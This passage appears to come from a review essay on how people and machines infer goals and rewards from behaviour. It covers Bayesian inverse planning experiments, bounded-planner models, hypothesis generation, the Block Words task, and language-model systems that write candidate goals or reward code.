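Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions specify which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope a small number will be enough.

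Choosing β ≥ 0 is one such assumption, and the agents of Evans and colleagues use a richer set. A designer can also let the planner vary while keeping it close to softmax choice. Mindermann and Armstrong describe one early attempt at this as promising. It starts with a softmax planner and adjusts its many parameters to fit a person's systematic errors.

The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for softmax learners also depends on the assumptions that the learner's reward estimates approach the true values fast enough and that the observer knows the sum of all the actions' rewards.

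*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests a more practical approach: collecting behaviour on tasks where the researchers already know the reward. Earlier work used such data to fit a model of how people plan, while this paper proposes training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. In the park, an experimenter could pay the walker a fixed sum for each step she saves and observe how often she misses a shortcut. The learner could then allow for the same rate of oversights on her ordinary walks. This assumes that she plans the same way in both settings. If she is more careful when money is at stake, the learner will mistake some of her everyday carelessness for a preference.

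## How people infer goals

Someone who sees a woman walk around a lawn instead of across it may guess within seconds that she wants to keep her shoes dry or stay in the shade, presumably without running value iteration over a grid of reward weights. Cognitive scientists still model this ability with the same equations as Bayesian IRL. They call it inverse planning because the observer works out which goal would make the actions a sensible plan.

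An observer has to come up with possible goals and then judge which fits. There is good evidence that people judge goals roughly as the Bayesian models do. There is less evidence about how people come up with the goals, and it doesn't suggest that they work through a complete list.

### Judging goals that the experimenter supplies

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of a dot moving through a maze. The maze was a 17-by-9 grid with a wall in it, and the letters A, B and C marked possible goals. Participants heard that each dot was a member of an intelligent alien species on its way to a goal.

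In the models, each straight step costs 1 and each diagonal step √2 until the alien reaches its goal, and it chooses its steps by softmax. Baker and colleagues combined this planner with three priors over goals:

- **Fixed goal.** The alien heads for one square throughout.
- **Changing goal.** After each step, the alien may switch to a different goal, with probability γ.
- **Subgoal.** With probability κ, the alien visits some other square on the way to its final goal.

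They also tested a simple heuristic, which assumes the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards. This is equivalent to the changing-goal model with γ = 1, which ignores every step before the last.

The three experiments set different tasks. In the first, 16 people watched 99 clips that stopped before the alien arrived, and rated how likely each letter was. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and rated what the alien had "in mind" at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien, and rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. These are the correlations between each model and the average human judgment, estimated by a method that guards against overfitting:

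| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic does almost as well as the best model because the alien walks straight towards its goal in most clips. Their predictions differ when the wall has a gap. Suppose the alien could have reached B quickly through the gap but walks round the end of the wall instead. Just past the wall, its latest steps fit A and B equally well, so the heuristic rates the two goals nearly equal. Participants rated A almost twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap. They were considering a route the alien had not taken, which the softmax denominator also includes.

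If the alien then turned sharply towards B, participants switched to B at once. The changing-goal model switched too, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A because of the earlier steps. In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models had to give the same answer for every point on a path, which is why they did so badly.

In the third experiment, participants expected a detour if the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same square, but not if a wall explained the bend in its path. A subgoal can explain any odd path, but an observer using Bayes' rule won't always infer one, because each possible subgoal has a low prior probability. Suppose the prior gives subgoals a total probability of 0.6, shared equally among the 136 squares of that experiment's grid. Each square then has a prior probability of 0.0044 of being the subgoal, against 0.4 for no subgoal.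 If a detour through a particular square is 20 times as probable with that subgoal as without it, then after one detour "no subgoal" is still 4.5 times as probable as the subgoal. After a second detour through the same square from a different starting point, the subgoal is 4.4 times as probable as "no subgoal".

No single prior fitted all three experiments, and the best settings also varied. The best-fitting probability of switching goals was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants inferred what kind of goals the aliens had from the clips as a whole. They found that, in each experiment, the model that gave the clips the highest probability also best matched people's judgments. This fits their suggestion, although they made it after seeing the results.

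The assumption that agents take efficient routes has independent support. Earlier studies found that infants between six and twelve months old expect a moving shape to keep taking the most efficient route to its goal after the obstacles change.

But the experiments could not show how people come up with possible goals, because the letters were on the screen and, in the third experiment, one of the two routes already passed through the subgoal. More recent work often has the same restriction. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people judged which of two finished arrangements of blocks an agent was trying to build. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with their judgments of goals and actions. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the approach to people's beliefs and to the relationship between two people.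 In robotics, according to *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), much of the work on inferring a human partner's goal still uses a finite set of goals.

### Planners with a limited budget

The 2009 models compute the best route to every goal from every square. This is easy in a small maze, but Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, argue that human observers could do it only in the simplest problems. They instead assume that the agent doesn't plan all the way to its goal.

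In this model, the agent draws a random search budget, the largest number of states it will explore before it moves. The budget averages about 40 states with the settings used for most tests. The agent searches until the budget runs out, follows a partial plan to a promising state it has found, and plans again from there. For each possible goal, the observer keeps a partial plan and extends it only when the agent reaches its end or departs from it.

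This model can infer an agent's goal even from a failed attempt to reach it. In one maze, each key opens one door and is then used up. An agent that wants the blue gem spends its first key on the nearest door towards it, without realising that it should have collected two other keys first. A perfect planner with that goal would never do this, but one with a small planning budget might well, so the mistake is evidence that the agent wanted the blue gem.

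In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal in ten such mazes, including six in which it took an inefficient route or failed. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgments, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with softmax choice. When an agent turned back to fetch a key, Bayesian IRL often treated the steps back as random slips and kept favouring the wrong gem. Eight people are too few for precise figures, but the difference is large.

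The new method also took less computation. It needed 3.3 seconds to start in these mazes, while value iteration ran for 3,326 seconds without converging. Both methods still chose from a list, which had 3 to 20 goals in the tests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a limitation, because the goals people pursue could easily be infinite in number.

### Thinking of a goal and judging it

*Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models* (Bonawitz and Griffiths, 2010) showed that a hint can change which explanations people think of without changing how they judge those explanations. Half of the 40 students in the study read a story in which teachers learned to predict the winners of a children's game by lining the children up by height. The other half read the same story with shirt colour in place of height. All the students then tried to work out why some toy blocks lit up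 when they touched others. The blocks followed a hidden ranking, in which stronger blocks lit up weaker ones.

Students who had read about height were more likely to come up with the ranking. But when the researchers gave everyone a list of possible rules to rate, the story made no difference to their ratings. The students who had missed the ranking could recognise it as a good explanation once they saw it.

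This causes a problem for researchers who estimate people's priors from their judgments. Suppose a person thinks of a few hypotheses, where q(h) is the probability that hypothesis h comes to mind, and applies Bayes' rule to those alone with the prior p(h). Bonawitz and Griffiths prove that, with enough samples, this person's judgments look like those of someone who considers every hypothesis with a prior proportional to

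p(h) × q(h)

If two goals are equally plausible but one comes to mind four times as often, the estimated prior will give it four times the probability. A researcher who sees only the judgments can't tell whether people find a goal implausible or seldom think of it. The maze experiments avoided the problem by showing people the goals.

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, describe a similar pattern across many tasks, in which people come close to Bayes' rule when they are shown the hypotheses but make systematic errors when they have to produce their own. The paper explains both findings by assuming that people draw a few hypotheses at random, in a way that would give the right answer if they drew enough. Models of this kind don't always explain where the hypotheses come from. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) points out that those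 developed for children's reasoning treat the hypotheses as available in advance.

### Guessing a word from a stack of blocks

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models both how people think of possible goals and how they judge them. In the Block Words task, an agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells a word from top to bottom. Observers watch the moves and guess the word, knowing only that it is an English word of three to eight letters. The blocks in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 words.

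An exact Bayesian observer would simulate an agent spelling each of these words. With G words, a search budget of B per move and T moves, the computation grows as O(GBT). For 807 words, a budget of 100 and 12 moves, that is about 970,000 search steps. The total grows only linearly with G, but G may grow exponentially with the number of parts a goal can combine.

#### Proposal and filtering

The algorithm in the 2024 paper keeps at most N words in play. After each move, it does the following:

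1. **Propose N new words.** It looks at the tower that the agent has just added to and completes it into a word. If those letters don't look like part of a word, it checks whether the agent was uncovering a useful block. Failing that, it completes some other tower.
2. **Simulate an agent spelling each new word.** A planner with a limited search budget estimates how many moves the word would take after each possible next move.
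3. **Weight the new words.** A word's weight is its prior probability, times the probability of all the moves so far, divided by the probability of proposing it.
4. **Update the old words.** The algorithm multiplies the weight of each word already in play by the probability of the latest move.
5. **Resample.** It draws N words from the old and new ones together, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and merges any duplicates.

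The proposals come from a table of how often letters follow one another in English words. Looking up a completion takes about the same time however many words there are. With N = 2, the whole procedure takes at most about 18,000 search steps over 12 moves.

The division in the third step stops familiar words from counting twice. If "pink" comes up three times as often as "link", each copy counts for a third as much. People who think of a few hypotheses and judge only those, as in Bonawitz and Griffiths's analysis, do not make this correction. Even with the correction, a word that never comes up gets no weight.

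#### How a later move refutes "pink"

In the paper's example, the agent puts i on top of n and k, and "pink" comes to mind. Then the agent puts t on top of p. The i, n and k still make "pink" a natural completion, but an agent trying to spell that word would be unlikely to cover the p.

For example, suppose p stands alone on the table and t starts on top of an l, so that "link" is also possible. Each transfer of a block counts as one move. An agent can complete "pink" in one move by putting p on i. If it first puts t on p, it has to take t off again, so the word takes three moves. An agent spelling "link" has to move t to uncover the l, so the word takes a minimum of two moves whether t goes on p or on the table.

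The agent has eight possible moves. With β = 1, the probability of putting t on p is 0.06 if the word is "pink" and 0.33 if it is "link". If the two words were equally probable before this move, the probability of "pink" falls to 0.15. An algorithm that draws two words with these probabilities loses "pink" 73% of the time, though a later proposal can bring it back.

#### The experiment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people, who each saw 8 of 16 scenarios. At several points the animation paused, and participants could add words to their list of guesses or remove them. There were four kinds of scenario:

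- **Bottom-up friendly.** The agent builds the word more or less in order, so completing the visible letters is enough.
- **Irrational alternatives.** Some natural completions no longer make sense given the agent's moves, as with "pink".
- **Garden paths.** The first moves seem to start one word, but they turn out to be preparation for another.
- **Uncommon words.** The target is long or rare: "aft", "chump", "wizard" or "banish".

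To compare a model with people, the researchers took the smaller of the model's and people's probabilities for each word, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger ones. The result is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no word in common. The researchers compared their algorithm with exact enumeration and with the proposals alone, which leave out the simulated planner.

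| Method | Overlap with people | Probability of the right word | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word enumerated | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.31 |
| Proposals and filtering, 2 words | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Proposals and filtering, 50 words | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Proposals alone, 2 words | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0004 |

The combined model had an overlap of 0.33 to 0.36 at every value of N, and two words at a time fitted people best. Proposals alone reached 0.30 to 0.32. An overlap of 0.35 means the model's and participants' distributions share roughly 52% of their probability, compared with 47% for exact enumeration.

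With 50 words, the combined model was also slightly better than enumeration at finding the right word, even though it is an approximation. This is possible because enumeration is exact only if its assumptions about planning and word choice are correct. The rule for completing visible letters probably happened to suit these 16 scenarios, which the researchers designed by hand.

The differences between scenarios are more informative than the averages. When the agent's actions made some natural completions implausible, people were considerably more accurate than the proposals alone. In one scenario, the agent put m on top of f, which counted against both "make" and "fake" and left "take" as the best guess. People's guesses reflected this, as did those of both models with a simulated planner, but the proposals alone did not. This is good evidence that people check their guesses against what a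 sensible agent would do.

People's guesses also differed from exact enumeration. Early in a scenario, they favoured words that completed the first few stacked letters, while the exact probabilities were spread over many more words. In one garden-path scenario, the misleading start left people still guessing "atom" and "custom" after eight moves. The combined model with two words made the same mistake because it had kept those words from earlier moves. With more words, it tended to avoid such mistakes because it proposed new candidates after every move and had room to keep the good ones.

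#### How far the results go

Two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44, so even the best model missed something that people had in common. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the words people guess in a game differ from those common in ordinary text. Raw word frequencies fit badly, and the researchers had to flatten them considerably to get the results above. They tuned the flattening and other settings to the same guesses they used to compare the models, so part of the small lead over enumeration may come from this tuning.

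The researchers also excluded 175 of the 800 responses because they thought the participants had misunderstood the instructions. In 36 of these, the participant never updated their guesses, and in the other 139 they added guesses but never removed any. Some of these participants may have understood the instructions but not filtered their guesses, and excluding them makes the remaining participants look more like the filtering model.

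People may have listed few words because of how they were paid. A correct word earned 10 cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, so naming only the most probable word maximizes the expected payment, even for someone with hundreds of words in mind. The model that considers two words at a time may therefore have fitted best because of what people reported as well as what they considered. The variation between participants is better evidence of sampling, although some of it arises because people know different words. It was closest to the variation between runs of the two-word model, whereas exact enumeration gives the same answer every time.

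### Where people depart from enumeration

People seem to consider few goals, and which ones they consider depends on context and familiarity. In the "chump" scenario, the moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely, and most participants didn't think of "chump" until the last move. Exact enumeration gave "chump" a substantial probability two moves earlier, despite assigning it a low prior because the word is rare. For the participants, its rarity also kept it from coming to mind, and until it did, they couldn't count any moves as evidence for it.

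The goals people think of also have more structure than a list of weights. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. They translated 98 games into short computer programs that award points for what a player does. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Participants reused familiar parts. Of the 126 distinct parts, the five most common accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, and half appeared only once. Many games involved throwing balls or stacking blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

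Some ordinary goals cannot be expressed as a list of weights on the present state. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses a 2021 theorem that for every finite environment of the kind used in an MDP, there is some way of dividing policies into good and bad that no reward depending only on the latest step can reproduce.

Suppose a woman walks back and forth between her home and a café, and can take the lawn or the pavement each time. She doesn't mind which, as long as she comes back the way she went. An ordinary reward gives one discounted total for her choice on the way out and another for her choice on the way back, and the value of a policy is the sum of the two. The values of "lawn both ways" and "pavement both ways" therefore add up to the same amount as the values of the two mixed policies, so no ordinary reward can make both consistent policies better than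 both mixed ones. A designer could solve this by including her outward route in the state, but only if they had already thought that it might matter.

Davidson and colleagues propose using programs like theirs, instead of a small predefined list, as a prior for inferring other people's goals, but they have not yet tested this. Their participants invented goals for themselves and were asked for a scoring system, so the games aren't evidence that people think of other people's goals in the same form. They also note that a goal such as doing well in school has no obvious translation into a program.

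People add and remove goals as they watch, while enumeration only changes the probabilities on a fixed list. In Block Words, participants could remove "pink" after one move and add "link" after the next. This keeps the list short but makes a discarded goal hard to recover. If the agent takes t back off p, an observer who has enumerated every word can immediately raise the probability of "pink", which was never quite zero, but someone who has dropped the word has to think of it again.

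As a result, people make errors that enumeration avoids. They hold on to "atom" and "custom" after a misleading start, and they miss "chump" when easier words are available. Evidence can still mislead an observer who scores every word with the right model of the agent, but the order in which ideas come to mind cannot.

### The ideal answer and the mental process

Enumeration can be defended as a computational-level explanation, which specifies a problem and the best answer to it. Cognitive scientists distinguish this from an algorithmic-level explanation, which describes how the mind reaches an answer. Baker and colleagues present their models as ideal observers, which puts them at the computational level. Proposal and filtering also approximates the same posterior as enumeration, and the approximation improves as the number of candidates grows.

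This is a good defence of the maze experiments, because the participants could see all the goals and their answers were close to ideal, however they reached them. But in Block Words, exact enumeration also mispredicts some answers. It predicts that observers will consider "chump" two moves before most of them do.

To save the prediction by giving "chump" an even lower prior, we would have to change the prior whenever something brought a goal to mind, as the story about children's heights did for the students with the blocks, and change it back when an experimenter supplied a list. A prior that varies this way describes what people think of, which is the part of the process the defender wanted to leave out.

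A different defence is that enumeration is a standard for how well an observer could do. By that standard, missing "chump" is a mistake, and a computer with enough time should score every word. This works for Block Words because a dictionary already exists, but nobody has listed all the reasons a person might have for walking round a lawn. The answer is ideal only relative to the list of candidates, and the list of four grass weights left out the walker's fear of the dog, which a passer-by who heard barking might have thought of.

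The standard also leaves out the effort of thinking. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues subtracted a penalty for every word an observer considered, enumeration always did worse than proposal and filtering. If the penalty for simulating the agent was high enough, proposals alone did best. In the scenarios with irrational alternatives, people earned more than any version of the proposal-only method, which suggests that checking their guesses was worth the effort.

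The form of a goal can matter for the same reason. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. The two recommend much the same behaviour, so a model based only on behaviour would not distinguish them. But it is easier to start planning from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

The success of proposal and filtering depends heavily on the proposal rule. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced theirs with a cruder one, which completed any tower on the table instead of looking first at the one the agent had just touched, the overlap with people at two words fell from 0.35 to 0.29, below the 0.31 for exact enumeration. Their original rule works only for words, and they suggest extracting similar knowledge about other kinds of goals from language models.

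## Language models that write candidate goals and rewards

The proposal rule for the block words needed only a table of how often letters follow one another, but a rule that suggested why someone might walk round a lawn would need broad knowledge of what people want. Language models learn much of this knowledge by being trained to predict text that people have written.

In goal inference, a language model can propose candidate goals, score them against the observed behaviour, or write the model of the agent and its surroundings that a planning program uses to score them.

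### Reward functions written as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to propose candidates. Their method works as follows:

1. **Write.** The language model reads some expert demonstrations and writes a first set of reward functions as Python programs. Each program takes a state and returns a number.
2. **Score.** The method measures how well each program separates the expert's states from "negative" states, which at first come from an agent acting at random.
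3. **Mutate.** The method picks a program, with a softmax that favours high scores. It shows the language model the code, some states that the program misjudged and the rewards it gave them, and asks for a corrected version. The best programs survive, and the method returns to step 2 for the next generation.
4. **Train.** After many generations, the method trains a policy on the best program alone. It can add the states this policy visits to the negative set and start the search again.

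The score, called fitness, comes from an earlier method with neural-network rewards, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL):

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

Here r(s) is the program's reward for the state, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes the action recorded in that state. D(s) acts as an estimate of the probability that the state came from the expert. Fitness is always below zero and approaches zero as the program separates the two sets more sharply.

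The learner computes fitness just by running the program on stored states, without solving a forward problem. A search with 20 mutations in each of 100 generations takes 2,000 calls to the language model, about the average that Sapora and colleagues report per simulated-robot task. Those tasks had ten rounds of policy training, so the method never solved the forward problem for the great majority of candidates.

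#### What fitness measures

The drawback of this saving is that a program can separate the two sets without describing what the expert wants. Suppose the woman in the park walks along both stretches of pavement to the café, while a random walker spends equal time at the gate and on the lawn. One program gives 2 for the café and −2 for the lawn, which is roughly what she wants. Another gives 2 for the café or pavement and −2 for the gate or lawn. We set π(a | s) to 0.5 everywhere to keep the arithmetic short.

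| Program | Fitness against the random walker | Fitness after one round of training |
|---|---|---|
| Café 2, lawn −2 | −0.96 | −1.18 |
| Café and pavement 2, gate and lawn −2 | −0.31 | −1.56 |

The second program does better at first because it also gives high rewards to the expert's states on the way to the café. But an agent trained on it would pace up and down the pavement forever, because arriving at the café ends the walk and the rewards. The last column shows the result after the method adds this agent's pavement states to the negative set, in equal number to the old ones. The second program now gives high rewards to half the negative states, so the first program does better.

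#### Results

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE in three settings. The first was MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the agent controls a legged body. The table shows average returns under the true reward. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) and AIRL train neural networks to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Each had 200 demonstrations.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL | AIRL |
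|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE clearly beat AIRL on Ant. On Hopper and Walker, the differences between the methods were no larger than the variation between runs. Both older methods beat GRACE on Humanoid, where each state is a long list of numbers. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models reason poorly about such lists.

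The second setting was BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". On all 20 levels, GRACE did at least as well with 8 demonstrations per level as GAIL did with 2,000. But GAIL learned from images, while GRACE's programs read a grid that already labelled every object, so GRACE's advantage may not come only from writing rewards as code. On three levels, GRACE's reward worked much better than the true one, probably because it gave partial credit for getting closer to the goal.

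In the third setting, Sapora and colleagues gave GRACE 8 to 12 demonstrations for each of three tasks in an Android phone's clock app. Its rewards separated expert screens from negative ones perfectly, and the researchers used them to train agents in AndroidWorld, a phone simulator. One reward program gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for correct digits and 100 for the exact time. The program also receives the user's instruction, such as setting a timer for six hours, so GRACE did not have to infer the whole goal from behaviour.

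#### Reading the code

Rewards written as code have the advantage that people can inspect them, but they should run the code as well as read it. According to a comment in the Hopper program, a negative value of the first feature earns a "strong bonus", but the next line subtracts reward. In total, a value of −1 reduces the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 reduces it by 2, so the program penalises the expert's typical values slightly more than the learner's. The program only lists the features that tend to be positive or negative in expert states, and doesn't mention hopping or moving forward.

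### Preferences written as sentences

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a language model writes a list of hypotheses about a person's preferences in plain English, then estimates how probable each possible action would be under each hypothesis. An ordinary program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

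In one test, GPT-4o had to work out which food an agent liked best. The agent walked past a Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, found it closed and turned back to eat Chinese food. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, and the correct one was that the agent preferred Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. The full method gave this hypothesis a probability of 0.484, while GPT-4o gave it 0.012 when asked for the probabilities directly.

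In a more open-ended test, Carol has to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's surprise birthday party and watches what Alice eats on four occasions. Another language model, Gemma 2, played Alice. On three occasions something kept Alice from eating what she liked, such as illness or being in a small town with only fast food and doughnuts. GPT-4o again wrote 20 hypotheses. The two correct ones were that Alice loved Thai food and that she loved Indian food. The method gave these two a total probability of 0.371, compared with 0.047 for direct prompting. (The paper's full list of probabilities gives slightly different totals, 0.374 and 0.026.) Direct prompting gave a total of 0.622 to three hypotheses about plain, cheap or comforting food.

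The full method did better because it took into account what else Alice could have eaten. In a town that sells only burgers and doughnuts, someone who loves Thai food will probably eat a burger too, so Alice's burger is hardly any evidence against her loving Thai food. The same reasoning applies to the walker whose way across the lawn was blocked by a hedge. But the result comes from a single story, and if all 20 hypotheses were equally likely, any two would have a combined probability of 0.10.

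Gelpí and colleagues also tested seven language models on ten restaurant scenarios, using a common list of hypotheses, and compared their answers with exact Bayesian inference. With GPT-4o, answers from the full method correlated with the exact answers at 0.94, compared with 0.22 for direct prompting. It made little difference whether GPT-4o or a program did the final arithmetic. With the smaller Gemma 2, the correlation was 0.68 when a program did the arithmetic and −0.06 when the model did.

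### Programs scored by a planner

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) use a language model only to propose candidates, which a robot's planner then scores. They want a robot to learn a task from one to three demonstrations. Each candidate is a Python program that takes a scene and returns goals, their order and any constraints. For example, a program might specify that all the utensils go in a pot, upright and in order of size. The robot can run the same program in a different kitchen with different utensils.

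The planner scores a program by applying softmax choice twice. It first compares the demonstrator's overall plan with other plans that would have met the same goals, so a detour counts as evidence for a subgoal only if a more direct plan was available. It then compares the demonstrator's movements with other movements that would have carried out the same plan.

The score also favours programs that explain something unlikely to happen by chance. Suppose that only one in 50 movements by someone who just wants a mug on a coaster would keep the mug upright throughout. If the mug does stay upright, the demonstration is 50 times as probable under a program that requires this as under one that does not. A second such demonstration raises the factor to 2,500. After each round, the language model is given the scores and told which subgoals or constraints failed, and it revises its programs.

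Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated tasks that involved moving coloured shapes around a table. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs. On the 25 simpler tasks, after three demonstrations, the highest-scoring program led to the right behaviour in 59% of new scenes, compared with 22% when the same model revised its programs without the planner's scores. On the other ten tasks, which had more complicated logic, the figures were 24% with the planner's scores and 14% without them.

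They also asked people to watch the demonstrations and describe each task. The correct program was among the method's top five about as often as people described the task correctly, but it ranked first less often. So in many of the failures, the language model had proposed the right program, but another one scored higher.

On a real robot arm, the method found the right program for three of four tasks, with either one or three demonstrations. In new scenes, which the researchers simulated from camera images, its success rate was 42% with one demonstration and 57% with three. Without the planner's scores, the language model never found the right program, and the success rate with three demonstrations fell to 10%. These percentages are rough because they come from only four tasks.

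The method can't infer a goal that the demonstrator never reached. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it elsewhere, the method assigns zero likelihood to every program that requires the mug to be on the coaster. The earlier model of agents with a limited planning budget could learn from such failures, but it worked in much simpler environments.

### Goals from actions and speech

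*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a kitchen robot that uses a system called BALI to listen to the person it works with and ask questions. The person might say she wants something sweet and healthy, then fetch oats and fruit. A language model lists the dishes she may be making and scores how well each fits her words and actions. The robot plans a few steps ahead and chooses an action that would help with the likely dishes.

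BALI decides when to ask a question by comparing the entropy of its probabilities over dishes with a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls. BALI chooses which question to ask by estimating the expected information gain. If oatmeal and a fruit parfait are both likely, it might ask whether the person wants something warm or chilled.

The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions covering 30 recipes, without giving the robot the list of recipes. They compared BALI with GOOD, an earlier method that infers open-ended goals from conversation alone.

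| Method | Steps at which the top guess was right | Steps at which the right dish was in the top three | Mistaken robot actions per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, Phi-4-mini | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

Watching the cook's actions barely improved the robot's top guess about which dish she was making, but it made the robot far more useful. Many dishes start with the same steps, so a robot can help without knowing the dish. The top guess improved once the robot could ask questions, and it asked about two per session.

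In a second experiment, the robot did have the list of 30 recipes. With questions, its top guess was right 64% of the time. This rose to 95% when it also had thousands of example action sequences for each recipe. The complete list of goals was much less useful without a good model of how people pursue them.

The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. The researchers also ran three trials with a real robot and members of their own group, who said each action aloud so the robot didn't have to recognise it.

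### Scoring a list that someone else wrote

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tests only how well language models score candidate goals. Each problem gives the model the rules of a small world, such as one where an agent stacks blocks or delivers packages, along with some of the agent's actions and a list of possible goals, 14 or 15 on average. The model must give each goal a score, with the scores adding up to 1. An answer counts as correct if the true goal gets the highest score, even if other goals tie with it.

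The comparison method uses landmarks, which are actions that any plan for a goal must include. It picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions.

| Method | Correct with 10% of the actions | With 50% | With all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
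| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% |

GPT-4o did no better when given the whole plan than when given a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on how likely each goal seemed in advance and did not use the additional evidence. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-OSS-20B led at 10% of the plan partly because it named more goals, 4.9 on average compared with 1.3 for the landmark method.

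The differences between models may depend on how much each one reasoned. GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200, little more than the answer required. The models had to give scores before any explanation, and the prompt did not mention that some actions might be missing. Gusmão and colleagues suggest testing whether models do better when they reason first.

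GPT-4o's failure here is consistent with its success in the restaurant scenarios. In those scenarios, it only had to judge how likely a single action was under one hypothesis, and Bayes' rule combined the evidence.

### Writing the whole model of the agent

A language model can also set up the problem before any candidates are scored. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a description of a situation and writes a formal model of it. The model specifies the possible actions and their effects, the agent's possible goals, beliefs and costs, and what the agent can see. Gemini also converts pictures of the scene into symbols. A Bayesian planner then infers the agent's goals and beliefs, starting from equal probabilities for all the options Gemini wrote.

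Changing the description can therefore change the inference. In one set of tests, an agent collects keys to open doors on the way to a gem. The same pictures came with different rules. In one version a door needed two keys, in another a key could be reused, and in a third a key opened only doors of a different colour. A route that was sensible under one rule could be strange under another, so an observer who ignored the text would misjudge the goal.

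Ying and colleagues compared the system's answers with human judgments on these puzzles and on two older experiments. The system matched human judgments substantially better than GPT-4o or OpenAI's o3 when those models answered directly. It also did better than a version in which Gemini wrote the same formal model but answered the questions itself instead of using the planner. But these tests provide little evidence about whether a language model can think of unexpected goals, because the possible gems were visible in the pictures.

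### Can generation supply the missing candidate?

These systems divide the work in different ways:

| Study | Language models | What they wrote | What scored the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapora and colleagues | GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Reward functions in Python | A formula applied to stored states |
| Gelpí and colleagues | GPT-4o, with six others in one test | Sentences about preferences | The language model's likelihoods and Bayes' rule |
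| Zandonati and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Programs that set goals and constraints | A robot's planner |
| *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi-4-mini | Names of dishes | Language models |
| Gusmão and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 3.5-9B | Nothing, since the list was given | The language model |
| Ying and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | A model of the agent and its world | A Bayesian planner |

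Generating candidates with a language model may solve the problem of the walker whose fear of a dog was not on the designer's list. The model could well produce fear of dogs as an explanation for avoiding a lawn, but there are three reasons to doubt that this is enough.

#### Familiar goals come first

Language models tend to generate what is common in their training text. Gelpí and colleagues warn that this could produce stereotyped hypotheses about people, which would then look more rational than they are because a Bayesian calculation supported them.

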